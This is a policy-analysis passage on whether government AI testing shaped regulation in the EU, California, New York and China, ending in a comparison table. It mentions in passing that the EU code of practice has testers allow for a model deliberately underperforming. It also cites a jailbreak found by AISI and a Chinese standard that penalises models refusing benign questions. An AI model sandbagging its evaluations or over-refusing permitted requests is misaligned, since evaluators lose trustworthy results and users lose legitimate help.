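To identify the most dangerous models, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Legislators can set such a threshold without testing any models, and developers can work out from their own records whether it applies. But training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The act also lets the European Commission designate a model for other reasons, including its benchmark results, so better tests could improve the choice of models without a new law.

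Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is complying with the act, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access through an API or by other means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

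The AI Office does not appear to have announced an evaluation under this power since it took effect in August 2026. Only four months have passed, and the office would normally ask for documents first. It may also lack the staff, as its critics fear. In 2025 the Commission invited contractors to bid for about €9 million of work on AI safety, including tests for cyber and biological risks. That could give the office results sooner than hiring would, but its own officials would learn less from tests that contractors designed and ran.

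The number of formal evaluations may understate the effect of the office's power to demand a model, because a developer that knows about this power might provide the model after an informal request. Outsiders would see little of this testing unless the office published the results.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reflects testing experience more clearly. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about 1,000 participants. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to test versions with few safeguards, try hard to draw out a model's abilities, and allow for the possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming. In many cases, it also calls for outside evaluators.

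These requirements closely resemble what AISI had been asking developers for since 2024. The code's drafters could have learned from AISI's publications, but nonprofit evaluators and some developers had recommended similar methods, and the code doesn't attribute the methods to any government test. At most, government testing influenced what the code requires in a test. There is no sign that a finding about a particular model changed the code.

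The code is voluntary, but it has more legal force than NIST's guidance because following it is a recognised way to comply with the act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. If AISI's methods did influence the code, British testing has had more effect on European requirements than on British ones.

### Two American states that did no testing

California and New York both regulated frontier AI without testing any models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on new models when they release them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both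 laws with a later one in Illinois as measures about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill than SB 53 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's report, published in June 2025, drew on academic research, the history of other industries and what developers had chosen to publish about their models' dangerous abilities. The state then passed SB 53, which took up the report's emphasis on transparency and made developers publish more.

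A government evidently does not need its own testers to pass a binding AI law. California passed one without any, while Britain has AISI but no such law. But the lack of testers may help explain the kind of law the states passed. A legislator can require a company to publish its safety policy without knowing whether the policy is any good. Requiring safeguards to withstand seven hours of expert attack takes someone who knows that seven hours is achievable and how to measure it.

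Disclosure laws still have an advantage over voluntary testing, because a developer can't withdraw from them. State officials may also learn things from the incident reports that AISI and CAISI would learn only if a company chose to tell them. But the states will mostly review what companies report, a method with the weaknesses that the Cutter vaccine records exposed.

### China's tests before launch

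China has linked testing to permission to launch since 2023. Under its rules on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion must first complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company usually runs the tests itself or pays someone else to, then submits the results. Officials can then put questions to the model themselves.

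A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out what the assessment should contain. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

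The second refusal requirement is sensible because, without it, a company could pass the test by building a model that refused almost everything. Someone who had tested chatbots would probably think of this requirement, but so would many engineers who had used one.

Regulators had some opportunity to learn from experience. They approved the first group of services in August 2023, and a draft of the standard appeared in October. By the time the final version followed four months later, they had seen many companies' assessments. However, the authorities don't publish the test results or explain how these affected the standard, so the case that testing influenced it rests on timing and the regulator's close involvement.

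The tests also serve a different purpose from AISI's. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model could pass while being very good at cyberattacks. Chinese regulators have statutory access to models and can block a launch, so they don't need developers' goodwill. But they aren't independent of the political leadership, whose priorities the tests are partly meant to enforce.

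### How the cases compare

The table gives a verdict on each measure. "Possible" means that the timing and content fit but another explanation is at least as good.

| Measure | Binding on developers? | Best evidence that government tests mattered | Main alternative explanation | Influence of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST misuse guidance, 2025 draft | No | More advice on testing after the first tests | Public comments | Possible |
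| CAISI benchmark guidance, 2026 draft | No | The testers wrote it | Outside research on testing | Probable |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | AISI had confirmed Mythos's cyber abilities | Anthropic's announcement | Possible, but secondary |
| Export order on Anthropic | Yes, for one company | AISI found a jailbreak three days earlier | Amazon's report | Possible |
| August testing framework | No | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown |
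| September accord | No | AISI's July incident | Companies' own incidents | Possible, but small |
| EU AI Act | Yes | None, because it came first | Political negotiation | None likely |
| EU code of practice | Indirectly | Methods similar to AISI's | Other evaluators and developers | Possible, for methods only |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Neither state tested models | Expert advice and company disclosures | Little or none |
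| China's standard | In practice | Regulators saw assessments before finishing it | Political priorities and engineering practice | Possible |

The two measures with the clearest links to testing experience, CAISI's benchmark guidance and the EU code, both deal with how to run a test. Testers know more about that than anyone else in government, and recommendations such as reading a model's transcripts cost little. Decisions about whether a model may be released have larger financial consequences, and companies and politicians have more reason to fight over them.

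Tracing documents this way is bound to miss some influence. The NSA may have based its threshold on hundreds of careful tests, and an AISI briefing may have changed a minister's mind without being mentioned in any published document. Tests can also prevent bad rules. If a reassuring result led officials to drop a ban they were considering, the public might never hear about the test or the ban. The lack of a citation is therefore weaker evidence that tests had no influence in Washington, where much of the testing is classified, than in California, where there were no government tests to cite.

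Some of the missing evidence probably exists, and Congress could ask for it. The drafts of Executive Order 14409 from April to June would show whether officials changed anything after AISI's report on Mythos, and the Commerce Department's files should record whose jailbreak it was responding to on 12 June.
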